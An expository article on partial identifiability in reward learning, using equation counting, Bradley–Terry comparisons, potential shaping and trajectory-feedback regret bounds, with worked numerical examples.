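# When preferences, scores or demonstrations do not determine a unique reward function

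## Reward functions and the equations that feedback supplies

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each option, or to each action in each state of an environment, with higher numbers for better ones. Designers use reward functions to specify what an artificial agent should do, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one by hand. In reward learning, people instead supply scores, comparisons or demonstrations, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would account for them. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning when the data are demonstrations, and usually reward modelling when the data are scores or comparisons.

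Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that many reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited, so collecting more of the same kind does not help. Much of the problem can still be handled with school algebra, by writing each piece of feedback as a linear equation in the unknown rewards and counting the equations that don't follow from the others.

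### States, actions and return

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same title, gives the example of a cyclist on a short road with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. The state is the cyclist's position, and the actions are riding forward and riding back. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100.

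A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state, such as "always ride forward". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Riding straight home from the far end takes three moves with a reward of −1 and one with a reward of 100, for a return of 97. A cyclist who turns back once makes two extra moves at −1 each, for a return of 95.

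Most of the theory discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward of the opening move, R₁ that of the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9 the direct ride is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9 = 70.19. If a move can turn out in several ways, the environment also includes transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the current state and action. An optimal policy is then one with the highest expected return.

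Much of this apparatus is often unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes language model training with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Many methods treat prompts as independent of one another, so the reward is a single number for each response, with no sum over a trajectory.

### Turning feedback into constraints

A score is the easiest kind of feedback to translate into an equation. The bicycle road has seven possible moves (four forward, three back), so an unknown reward function has seven unknown values. If somebody reports that the direct ride has a return of 97, the rewards of the four forward moves must add up to 97, which is one linear equation. It does not determine how the 97 is divided among those moves, and it does not include the rewards of the three backward moves. With discounting, the equation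 is still linear, but its coefficients are powers of γ.

Comparisons need an assumption about how people answer. A response model is the assumed rule that links a reward function to the answers or behaviour observed, and the most common one for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The probability that a judge prefers option i to option j is

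P(i over j) = exp(r(i)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))]

where r(i) is the reward of option i. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a widening gap pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. Now divide by the probability of the opposite answer. The denominators cancel and leave odds of exp(r(i) − r(j)), and taking logarithms gives

log odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j).

The preference probability determines the difference in reward exactly. If 69% of judgements favour i, the odds are about 2.23 to 1, and the difference is the natural log of the odds, about 0.8. The probability is a nonlinear function of the rewards, but the log odds are linear in them, so linear algebra applies.

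A single report that i is better than j, without a probability, supplies only the inequality r(i) > r(j). This excludes half of the candidate reward functions, but the rest can still vary in as many dimensions as before. Demonstrations also supply equations or inequalities, depending on how the demonstrator picks actions in the response model.

### Identification, rank and equation counting

Econometricians have studied this kind of problem for about a century, and their vocabulary fits it well. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) starts from what one could learn from unlimited data of a given kind. Two values of an unknown quantity are observationally equivalent if the same data could arise from either. The identified set contains every value observationally equivalent to the true one. The quantity is identified if that set has one member, and partially identified if the data exclude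 some values but leave several. Rewards are seldom identified in the strict sense, so writers on reward learning usually add a qualification, such as "identified up to an additive constant".

For linear data the identified set has a simple shape. Put the d unknown rewards into a vector r and write the feedback as

Ar = y

where the constraint matrix A has one row for each equation and y holds the observed scores or log odds. Equations are independent if none of them follows from the others. The rank of A is the number of independent rows. The null space of A is the set of all vectors v with Av = 0, and each nonzero v in it is an unresolved direction: adding v to the rewards leaves every equation satisfied.

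**Equation counting.** If Ar = y has a solution and A has rank k, then the solutions leave exactly d − k dimensions free.

*Proof.* Take one solution r₀. If r is another, then A(r − r₀) = y − y = 0, so r differs from r₀ by a vector in the null space. Conversely, adding any vector in the null space to r₀ gives a solution. It remains to find the dimension of the null space. Eliminate unknowns from Av = 0 until k equations remain, each expressing a different unknown in terms of the other d − k. Those d − k unknowns may take any values, and once they have values the remaining k follow. The null space therefore has dimension d − k. ∎

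This is first-year linear algebra and is not specific to rewards. It is the trivial case against which the published theorems should be compared. A theorem about reward learning adds something only if it does more than subtract the number of independent equations from the number of unknowns. For instance, it might find the rank for a whole class of environments or deal with data that are not linear equations.

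Lewbel recalls an old distinction between the order condition, which requires as many equations as unknowns, and the rank condition, which requires enough of those equations to be independent. Meeting the order condition is typically necessary but not sufficient. Similarly, the size of a preference dataset does not show that it determines a reward. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much a user cares about each of several qualities from choices between pairs of outputs. They show that the choices carry no direct information in directions outside the span of the observed differences between outputs, so the number of comparisons does not by itself determine how uncertain the answer is. If the two outputs in every pair differed only in length, a thousand choices would still leave open how to weigh accuracy against tone.

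The same point holds for any reward that is a weighted sum of features, because each comparison gives an equation in the weights whose coefficients are the differences in features between the two options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) states the usual requirement for recovering every weight, which is that the feature differences span the whole feature space. Equivalently, the matrix of differences must have full rank.

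### Three responses, three equations

Suppose many judges compare three responses to one prompt, the Bradley–Terry model holds, and the preference probabilities are known exactly. Each row below is one equation.

| Comparison | Coefficient of r(A) | Coefficient of r(B) | Coefficient of r(C) | Log odds | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| B over C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 60% |
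| A over C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.2 | 77% |

There are three equations and three unknowns, which looks like enough. But the row for A over C is the sum of the other two, on both sides: r(A) − r(C) is r(A) − r(B) plus r(B) − r(C), and 1.2 is 0.8 plus 0.4. The rank is 2, and 3 − 2 = 1 dimension stays free. A vector lies in the null space only if its three entries are equal, so the complete list of solutions is

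r(A) = c + 1.2, r(B) = c + 0.4, r(C) = c

for any number c. Rewards of 1.2, 0.4 and 0 produce the same three probabilities as rewards of 101.2, 100.4 and 100. Fang and colleagues describe the two usual conventions for choosing c, which are to make the rewards sum to zero or to set one option's reward to zero. Either is fine for reporting results. Neither adds any knowledge about the responses.

The surplus grows quickly with the number of options. Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities for n options, but only n − 1 free parameters in the Bradley–Terry model. Ten responses give 45 probabilities and 9 parameters.

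The redundant equation is still useful because it tests the response model. If the log odds of A over C had been 0.5, no rewards would satisfy all three equations, which would be evidence against the model. Fixing c requires another kind of question. A score of 2 for response C would fix c and give A a reward of 3.2 and B a reward of 2.4, but only if the scorer uses the same units as the log odds, which nothing guarantees.

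A is the best of the three responses whatever the value of c, so leaving c free does not affect that choice. But if a response is good enough to send only when its reward is above some fixed threshold, whether A qualifies depends on c. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that ambiguity is harmless in an application if all the compatible reward functions lead to the same outcome there.

### Constants, scale and potentials

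An additive constant is the plainest change that comparisons fail to reveal. A change of scale is another, although the example above hid it. The Bradley–Terry model as written fixes how noisy the judges are. Let that vary by introducing a temperature τ, so that

log odds of i over j = [r(i) − r(j)] / τ,

and rewards of 1.2, 0.4 and 0 with τ = 1 become indistinguishable from rewards of 12, 4 and 0 with τ = 10. Judges who see small differences clearly and judges who see large differences dimly give the same answers. Shen and colleagues get round this by requiring the weights on their reward dimensions to add up to one, which leaves τ to absorb the rest. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats a related model in which every response has its own average reward and its own spread. Multiplying all the averages and all the spreads by one positive number leaves the preference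 probabilities as they were, and the remedy proposed there is to collect absolute judgements alongside the comparisons. Bare choices never reveal scale, since r(i) > r(j) survives multiplication by any positive number.

The remaining change involves states and moves, so we return to the bicycle example. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward move between positions to make the cyclist learn faster. Each forward move now earns 2 and each backward move still earns −1, so a cyclist who shuttles between two neighbouring positions gains 1 per round trip and never has a reason to go home. Klassen cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal without penalising it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

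Subtracting the bonus on the return leg fixes this. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, gives home a potential of 9, and adds the change in potential to each move's reward. The direct ride now has a return of 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, and the ride with one turn back has a return of 104. Both returns have risen by 9, so the gap between them is still 2.

In general, let Φ be a function that assigns a number to every state. Potential shaping replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ with

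R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because every term between the two ends, such as γΦ(s₁), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the trajectory never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero, and the return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. Similarly, the net climb along a hillside path depends only on where the path starts and ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes this comparison exact by treating potential shaping as a gradient. When trajectories never end, adding a constant b to the reward of every move is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to −b/(1 − γ) in every state.

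The differences in expected return between policies that start from the same state therefore don't change, and an optimal policy stays optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling may make a bad policy look optimal.

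Shaping is hard for an observer to detect for the same reason that it is safe for a designer to use. On the bicycle road, exact undiscounted returns for every possible ride home from the far end supply only four independent equations for the seven unknown rewards. The three remaining degrees of freedom are the potentials of the three positions in between. A soft-optimal agent maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, so it takes better actions more often without always taking the best one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard result that demonstrations from such an agent in a known environment identify the reward only up to a potential, however rich the data. But Skalse and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments, which may begin and end anywhere, rule out shaping completely, because Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) then differ from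 one fragment to the next.

### Missing equations, sampling noise and wrong response models

The discussion so far assumes exact probabilities and a correct response model. Neither assumption holds for real data, and it helps to distinguish the resulting kinds of uncertainty because they need different remedies.

The problem described above is that there are too few independent constraints. In the example of the three responses, c is no more constrained after a million judgements of each pair than after ten. This is why Lewbel puts identification logically before estimation, because there is no point in estimating more precisely a number that even unlimited data could not determine.

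Preference probabilities have to be estimated from a finite number of judgements, which introduces sampling noise. If 69 of 100 judgements favour A over B, the estimated log odds are 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.22, so anything from roughly 0.4 to 1.2 is plausible. With 10,000 judgements, the standard error falls to a tenth of that. Because of this noise, the estimated log odds almost never add up exactly around the three pairs, even when the Bradley–Terry model is right. Analysts therefore look for the rewards that make the observed answers most probable instead of trying to solve the equations exactly.

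A wrong response model is the hardest of these to deal with, since every count of independent constraints depends on the model that turned answers into equations. Sometimes the data reveal the error. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. No set of rewards reproduces these probabilities, and more data only make the contradiction clearer. In other cases the data show no sign of the error. If judges unwittingly give long responses an extra half point, their log odds still add up perfectly, but the inferred reward is a mixture of quality and length. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat ambiguity and misspecification as separate problems for similar reasons, and they doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human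 behaviour. Making the response model flexible enough to fit any quirk does not solve the problem either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if each pair of options may have its own default tendency towards one side, any rewards fit the comparison probabilities.

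## Counting independent constraints in scores and comparisons

A set of scores or comparisons gives a constraint matrix A, with one column per unknown reward and one row per observation. The rank of A, found by elimination, measures how far the observations determine the reward function. The nonzero solutions of Av = 0 are the directions that stay unresolved.

Suppose for now that all scores and preference probabilities are exact. The observed values appear only on the right-hand side of Ar = y, so the rank of A depends on which questions people answer, not on the answers they give. A designer can therefore count the independent constraints before collecting any data.

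### Comparisons among separate items

In the comparison graph, each item is a point, and a line joins two items if judges compare them. Two items belong to the same connected component if a path of lines joins them.

If a comparison graph has n items and c connected components, exact preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model give n − c independent equations for the items' rewards.

*Proof.* A comparison of i with j gives a row with 1 in the column of r(i), −1 in the column of r(j) and zeros elsewhere. A vector v is therefore in the null space exactly when v(i) = v(j) for every pair that judges compare. Along a path of lines v keeps the same value, so it is constant on each component. Conversely, any v that is constant on each component satisfies every equation. Choosing v means choosing one number per component, so the null space has dimension c, and by equation counting the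 rank is n − c. ∎

Only the last step of the proof is equation counting. The rest shows that the null space has one free constant for each component, which lets us determine when more comparisons stop helping. A new comparison raises the rank by exactly one if it connects two components, because it merges them, and leaves the rank unchanged if both items are already in the same component.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, describe a connected graph as an electrical network, with items as junctions, comparisons as wires and rewards as voltages. Adding the same constant to every voltage does not change any current. They collect the comparisons in a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons involving an item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between two items. If the graph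 is connected, the null space of the Laplacian contains only the constant vectors. Repeating a comparison changes the entries of the Laplacian but not its null space. Two networks with no wire between them would have two such constants, because the voltages in each could shift independently.

For a connected graph, Fang and colleagues note that one more linear equation identifies every reward, provided its coefficients don't add up to zero. If they do, the equation involves only differences in reward, which a connected graph already determines. Items can be connected indirectly. Tennis players from different decades never play each other, but a chain of opponents with overlapping careers puts them on one scale.

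The connected design with the fewest comparisons is a tree, which has n − 1 lines and no loops. For 1,000 items, 999 well-chosen pairs out of a possible 499,500 reach the maximum rank. Random selection needs more pairs, because a random graph typically becomes connected only when the probability of including each pair reaches about (log n)/n, or about 3,450 pairs for 1,000 items.

### Six items in two groups

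Suppose judges compare every pair among items A, B and C, and every pair among D, E and F, but never compare items across the two groups.

| Comparison | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | r(D) | r(E) | r(F) | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A over C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| D over E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
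| E over F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| D over F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2.0 |

There are six equations for six unknowns, but in each group the third row is the sum of the other two. The rank is 4, in agreement with n − c = 6 − 2, and two constants stay free:

r(A) = c₁ + 1.2, r(B) = c₁ + 0.4, r(C) = c₁
r(D) = c₂ + 2.0, r(E) = c₂ + 1.5, r(F) = c₂

A is the best of its group and D is the best of the other, but the comparisons don't determine which of the two is better. If c₁ and c₂ are equal, D is ahead of A by 0.8. If c₁ is 3 larger than c₂, even C beats D.

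One comparison across the groups fixes the difference between their constants. Suppose the log odds of C over F are 0.3, so that c₁ = c₂ + 0.3. The rank rises to 5, and the other eight cross-group probabilities follow by arithmetic. For example, D is ahead of A by 0.5, so A should beat D 38% of the time. Language model training has the same structure on a much larger scale, because people mostly compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt keeps its own constant.

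### Two steps and sixteen trajectories

Exact scores of six separate items would be the six rewards. Trajectory scores are less informative than the same number of item scores, because trajectories share parts.

Take an environment with states 1 and 2, actions a and b, and two time steps, and let the reward at the first step be a different function from the reward at the second. There are four state–action pairs (1a, 1b, 2a and 2b) at each step, so there are 8 unknowns. Assume that any pair can follow any other. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 trajectories, and 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 ways to compare two of them. Without discounting, the score of a trajectory that goes through pair x and then pair y is r₁(x) + r₂(y). The scores might be these:

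| First pair | then 1a | then 1b | then 2a | then 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1b | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2a | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2b | 5 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

The scores form an addition table, so the seven numbers in the top row and left-hand column determine the other nine. For example, the 11 in the corner is 5 + 6 − 0. The sixteen scores therefore supply at most seven independent equations for the eight unknowns.

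The scores supply exactly seven independent constraints on the eight rewards. A vector v is in the null space if v₁(x) + v₂(y) = 0 for all x and y. Changing x alone must leave the sum at zero, so v₁ is a constant k and v₂ is −k. This leaves one unresolved direction, which moves reward from one step to the other. For example, first-step rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5 with second-step rewards of 0, 3, 4 and 6 give the table above, and so do 10, 11, 12 and 15 with −10, −7, −6 and −4.

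Comparisons leave one more dimension free than scores do. All 120 log odds stay the same as long as v₁(x) + v₂(y) has the same value for every trajectory, even if that value is not zero. Both v₁ and v₂ must still be constant, but the two constants can be chosen separately. The rank is 8 − 2 = 6, so at least 114 of the 120 equations are redundant.

As in the three-response example, we can use the redundancy to test an assumption. Nine of the sixteen scores can be predicted from the other seven only if a trajectory's value is the sum of its rewards. If a judge gave a bonus for repeating the same pair, the scores on the diagonal of the table would be higher and the predictions would fail. If each trajectory could have any value, there would be 16 unknowns, and the 120 comparisons would have rank 15.

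Approval ratings can also act as scores. If the log odds of a thumbs-up equal the trajectory's total reward, an exact approval rate gives that total, not just a difference between totals, because a total of zero corresponds to 50% approval. Sixteen approval rates therefore give constraints of rank 7, as sixteen scores do.

### The general count

The same argument works for S states, A actions and H steps, if every sequence of state–action pairs is available. There are HSA unknowns. Changing the pair at only one step shows that v must be the same for all pairs at each step.

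- For scores, the H constants must add up to zero, so H − 1 dimensions stay free and the rank is HSA − (H − 1) = H(SA − 1) + 1.
- For comparisons, the constants may take any values, so H dimensions stay free and the rank is HSA − H = H(SA − 1).

With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 800 unknown rewards, one for each combination of state, action and step, and about 10³² trajectories. Comparing all the trajectories with one another gives 780 independent equations, and scoring all the trajectories gives 781.

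In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) prove that a learner given the exact preference probability for each query needs at least H(SA − 1) queries to identify the complete set of rewards compatible with every comparison. This number equals the rank just derived, and they prove it by counting the equations at each step. They also show that the minimum can be reached by comparing two versions of any trajectory that differ only in the state–action pair at one step. The other rewards cancel, leaving the difference between two rewards at that step. The queries for each step form a comparison graph whose items are the SA state–action pairs, which can be connected by a tree with SA − 1 lines. In the two-step example, this takes three comparisons per step.

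Drago and colleagues state the bound for learners that choose all their queries in advance, but it also holds for learners that choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, since the rank doesn't depend on the answers. This changes when judges report only which trajectory is better, which the paper treats separately. The count depends heavily on the assumption that a trajectory's value is a sum of rewards. Without it, they point out, a learner would have to include every trajectory in at least one query, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with H.

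Assuming the same reward function at every step reduces the two-step example to 4 unknowns. A trajectory that repeats pair x has a score of 2r(x), so the scores have rank 4 and determine the reward function completely. The comparisons have rank 3 and determine it only up to an additive constant. In the 20-step example, the rank falls from 781 to 40 for scores and from 780 to 39 for comparisons. The assumption that r₁(x) = r₂(x), rather than any additional data, rules out moving reward between steps. If the assumption is false, the inferred rewards will be wrong.

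### When some trajectories cannot occur

Drago and colleagues list one limitation of their method as the need to construct trajectories at will. An actual environment may not allow this. Suppose that in the two-step example, action a always leads to state 1, action b always leads to state 2, and the reward again differs between the steps. Only 8 of the 16 trajectories are then possible, because a first step of 1a or 2a can be followed only by 1a or 1b, and a first step of 1b or 2b only by 2a or 2b.

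The addition table splits into two 2 × 2 tables. Reward can move between the steps independently in each table, so the scores have rank 6 and leave two dimensions free. The two free numbers are potentials, one for each state at the second step. Adding Φ(1) to the first-step rewards that lead to state 1 and subtracting it from the second-step rewards in state 1 leaves every total unchanged, and the same holds for state 2. Comparisons have rank 5 because they also leave undetermined a constant added to every total. If judges compare only trajectories with the same starting state, each starting state has its own undetermined constant and the rank drops to 4.

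Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for environments with finitely many states and actions, discounting and no time limit. Exact scores of all trajectories that can occur determine the reward up to potential shaping in which every starting state has potential zero. Rewards for moves that never occur are also undetermined, because those moves have a column of zeros in the matrix. For Bradley–Terry comparisons of the same trajectories, the starting states may share any potential k, and this additional constant accounts for the difference between ranks 7 and 6 above. On the bicycle road, comparisons supply three independent equations, down from the four supplied by exact returns for the same rides.

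The theorem gives the form of the null space for all such environments, whereas a count covers only one. In the theorem's setting, the reward may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, so it can always include a potential term. In the example with all sixteen trajectories, the reward did not depend on the next state, and either state could follow any state-action pair. The potentials of the two states therefore had to be equal, so only a single constant could move between the steps.

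### Scores of whole policies

A person might instead score a policy by its expected discounted return, which is also linear in the rewards. Each entry in the policy's row is the expected number of visits to one state–action pair, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each entry by that pair's reward and adding the results gives the policy's score.

There are infinitely many policies if random ones count, but their rows are far from independent. The visits to a state must balance the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from other states, whatever the policy. Potential shaping gives the resulting bound quickly. Shaping changes a policy's score by minus the average potential of the starting state, and this average is the same for all policies. Consider the potentials whose average over starting states is zero. They form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions, and none of them changes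 any score. Different potentials also produce different changes to the reward. If two produced the same change, their difference Φ would satisfy γE[Φ(s′)] = Φ(s) everywhere, and with γ below 1 this is possible only if Φ is zero. At least |S| − 1 dimensions therefore stay free, and the rank is at most

|S||A| − (|S| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 1) + 1.

With 18 states and 5 actions, there are 90 unknown rewards, and policy scores give at most 18 × 4 + 1 = 73 independent constraints on them. There are 5¹⁸, or about 3.8 trillion, policies that always take the same action in the same state. Scoring all of them would still leave at least 17 dimensions of the reward free, and once 73 scores have given independent constraints, any further policy score is redundant. Comparisons between policies give at most 72 independent constraints, because they also leave the average potential of the starting state free.

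The environment reaches the bound if every state is reachable. Suppose adding v to the reward leaves every policy's score unchanged. Then every policy scores zero when v itself is the reward. Consider a policy that gives every action positive probability in every state, so that it visits every state. If one action were better than another in some state under v, shifting probability from the worse action to the better one would raise the score above zero. So all actions must be equally good in every state, which means that v(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s) is the expected return from s under v. This is potential shaping with Φ = −V. If some states are unreachable, their rewards can also change without affecting any score, so the rank is lower.

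Policy scores can't have a higher rank than trajectory scores in the same environment, and often have a lower one, because each policy's row is an average of trajectory rows. In the two-step example with different rewards at each step, if both starting states are possible and chance picks the second state regardless of the action, all sixteen trajectories occur and their scores have rank 7. The scores of all policies have rank 5, because no policy can make one second state more likely than another, and the effects of each state's rewards can't be separated in the average.

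### Estimating rewards from trajectory scores

Real scores contain noise, and an agent usually has to act while it is still learning the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies this problem in a setting where feedback arrives only at the end of each episode. The agent then sees which state–action pairs it visited and the total of the noisy rewards, but not the individual rewards. One motivating example is driving, where a person could score a whole drive but would be unlikely to score every action.

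With the same reward function at every step, each episode gives a row of visit counts. Put these rows into a matrix D and the observed totals into a vector y. The estimate is

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ Dᵀy

where λ is a small positive number and I the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large rewards. Without the penalty, the inverse would not exist whenever D left some direction unresolved.

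Suppose every trajectory so far has visited two particular pairs once each, with a total of 10. The estimate will be close to 5 for each pair, but the true rewards might be 9 and 1. Nothing in the totals favours 5 and 5, which come from the penalty. Efroni and colleagues prove a bound that allows for errors of this kind. With high probability, the sum

(d₁ · e)² + (d₂ · e)² + … + (dₖ · e)² + λ‖e‖²

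stays below a quantity that grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes k. Here e is the error in the estimated rewards and dᵢ the visit counts of episode i, so each dᵢ · e is the error in predicting a total that the agent has already seen. In the example, e is 4 for one pair and −4 for the other, and its contribution to every observed total is zero. The bound controls it only through the small λ term.

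If no policy can visit one of the two pairs without the other, this error will never affect a decision. If some policy can, the agent needs a reason to try it. One of the paper's algorithms chooses the policy with the highest estimated return plus a bonus, which is large for policies whose expected visits point in directions that earlier episodes covered poorly. A policy with a large bonus either turns out to be good or supplies a new, informative row, which shrinks its bonus. The agent therefore explores a direction only as long as some policy's return might depend on it.

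Efroni and colleagues measure success by regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy's return over K episodes. In a known environment, they bound this algorithm's regret by order SAH√K, up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode then falls roughly as 1/√K, so the agent's choices become nearly optimal on average even if the reward never becomes unique. Choosing the policy is computationally hard in general, so they also analyse a more practical algorithm that adds random noise to the estimated rewards and solves for the best policy under the result. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker. If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound rises to S²A³ᐟ²H³ᐟ²√K, provided SA is at least H.

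Later work improved these rates. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) achieves a regret of order √(SAH³K), which is nearly the best possible when K is large. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to very large or infinite state spaces, where the unknowns cannot be listed one by one. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes proportional to H³/ε² and to a measure of how hard the environment is to cover.

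Scoring each part of an episode separately does not necessarily help the agent learn faster. In the two-step example with different rewards at each step, separate scores would raise the rank from 7 to 8 and determine the reward completely. But the extra equation only fixes the constant k that moves between the steps, and k cancels in every total, so knowing it would not improve the choice of policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about noisy data. Each episode is divided into m equal segments, and the reward function is the same at every step. When the agent sees the summed reward of each segment, the best achievable regret hardly depends on m. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same for rewards that are weighted sums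 of d features, with matching upper and lower bounds of order d√(HK) when the environment is known.

Shorter segments help a great deal with thumbs-up ratings. Du and colleagues derive a regret bound with a factor of exp(Hr/2m), where H is the number of steps in an episode, r is the largest possible reward per step, and m is the number of segments rated per episode. They also show that an exponential factor of nearly this size is unavoidable. With 20 steps and r = 1, the factor is about 22,000 for one rating per episode and about 12 for four. A long segment's total reward can be so far from zero that nearly every rating is the same, whether the agent acted well or badly. Exact approval rates would remove the problem, because their log odds equal the total rewards, but estimating a rate very close to 0 or 1 accurately enough takes an enormous number of ratings.

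## Comparisons that reveal only which option is better

If a judge never makes mistakes and reports only which of two options is better, each answer gives an inequality such as r(A) > r(B) instead of an equation, so the rank of the constraint matrix no longer measures how much the judge has revealed.

When there are three unknown rewards, learning that option A is better than option B gives the inequality r(A) > r(B), which confines the rewards to a three-dimensional half-space on one side of the plane r(A) = r(B). An equation would confine them to a plane. If a reward function satisfies a finite list of strict inequalities, so does every reward function close enough to it. Any finite number of comparisons can therefore shrink the remaining region's volume but not reduce its dimension.

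### Three rewards between 0 and 1

If the rewards of options A, B and C each lie between 0 and 1, the possible reward functions fill a cube. The three rewards can be ranked in six orders. Swapping the names of the options turns any order into any other, so each order takes up one sixth of the cube.

| Answers so far | Orders left | Volume left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| A over B | 3 | 1/2 |
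| A over B, A over C | 2 | 1/3 |
| A over B, B over C | 1 | 1/6 |

With exact probabilities, comparing A with C was redundant once the other two comparisons were known, whatever their results. Here, it is redundant only for some answers. If A is preferred to B and B to C, the third answer is already determined. If A and C are both preferred to B, comparing A with C halves the remaining region.

A full ranking of ten options leaves 1/3,628,800 of the original volume of possible rewards, and the remaining region still has ten dimensions. In the three-option case, rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give the same ranking as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The gap between A and B can be anything between 0 and 1. Squaring all the rewards, or applying any other increasing function to them, can change the gaps but not the answer to any comparison.

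### Gaps that change the best action

The sizes of the gaps between rewards can matter when an action's outcome is uncertain, though they don't matter to someone who only wants the best of the three responses. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or gamble with an even chance of winning or losing, where losing has a reward of −10. If winning has a reward of 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the better action. If winning has a reward of 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the safe action is better. In both cases, a judge who compares outcomes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, so even unlimited answers don't reveal which action is better.

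The same difficulty arises without chance events. In a second example from the paper, the judge compares individual moves, and the agent can finish a task either in one move with a large penalty or in two moves with smaller penalties. Suppose the one-move route has a reward of −10. The two-move route is better if each of its moves has a reward of −4 and worse if each has a reward of −6, but in both cases the judge prefers a move with the smaller penalty to the one with the larger penalty.

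Other questions can recover the missing sizes. Having the judge compare the gamble itself with the safe action shows whether the reward for winning, w, is above or below 10. If the chance of winning is p, the gamble is better when pw > 10(1 − p), so changing p moves the threshold. A learner can then use binary search over p to find w to any precision, taking the loss of 10 as the unit. The paper relates this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, in which preferences among outcomes give only an order, while preferences among lotteries also give relative sizes.

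The result also depends on what the judge compares. Someone who judges decisions by their regret, or how far they fall short of the best available decision, rates a gamble the same whether it wins or loses. If w is 11, this judge prefers the gamble to the safe action in either case. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited noiseless comparisons of this kind always determine the optimal policies, though they leave many possible reward functions.

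### Questions needed for a complete ranking

Drago and colleagues also count how many noiseless questions are needed, meaning questions where the judge always prefers the trajectory with the higher total reward. As in their count for exact probabilities, there are S states, A actions and H steps. Each reward lies between 0 and Rmax. The goal is again to identify the complete set of compatible reward functions, which is more than a learner needs to find a good policy.

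If the learner must choose all its questions in advance, it needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 of them. Suppose x and y are two state–action pairs at the same step, and no question compares two trajectories that differ only in that one has x where the other has y. If the rewards of x and y are adjacent in the true order and almost equal, swapping them changes none of the answers. Questions about trajectories that also differ at other steps do not help, because a larger difference at one of those steps can decide the answer. The learner must therefore compare every two state–action pairs directly, which takes SA(SA − 1)/2 questions at each of the H steps.

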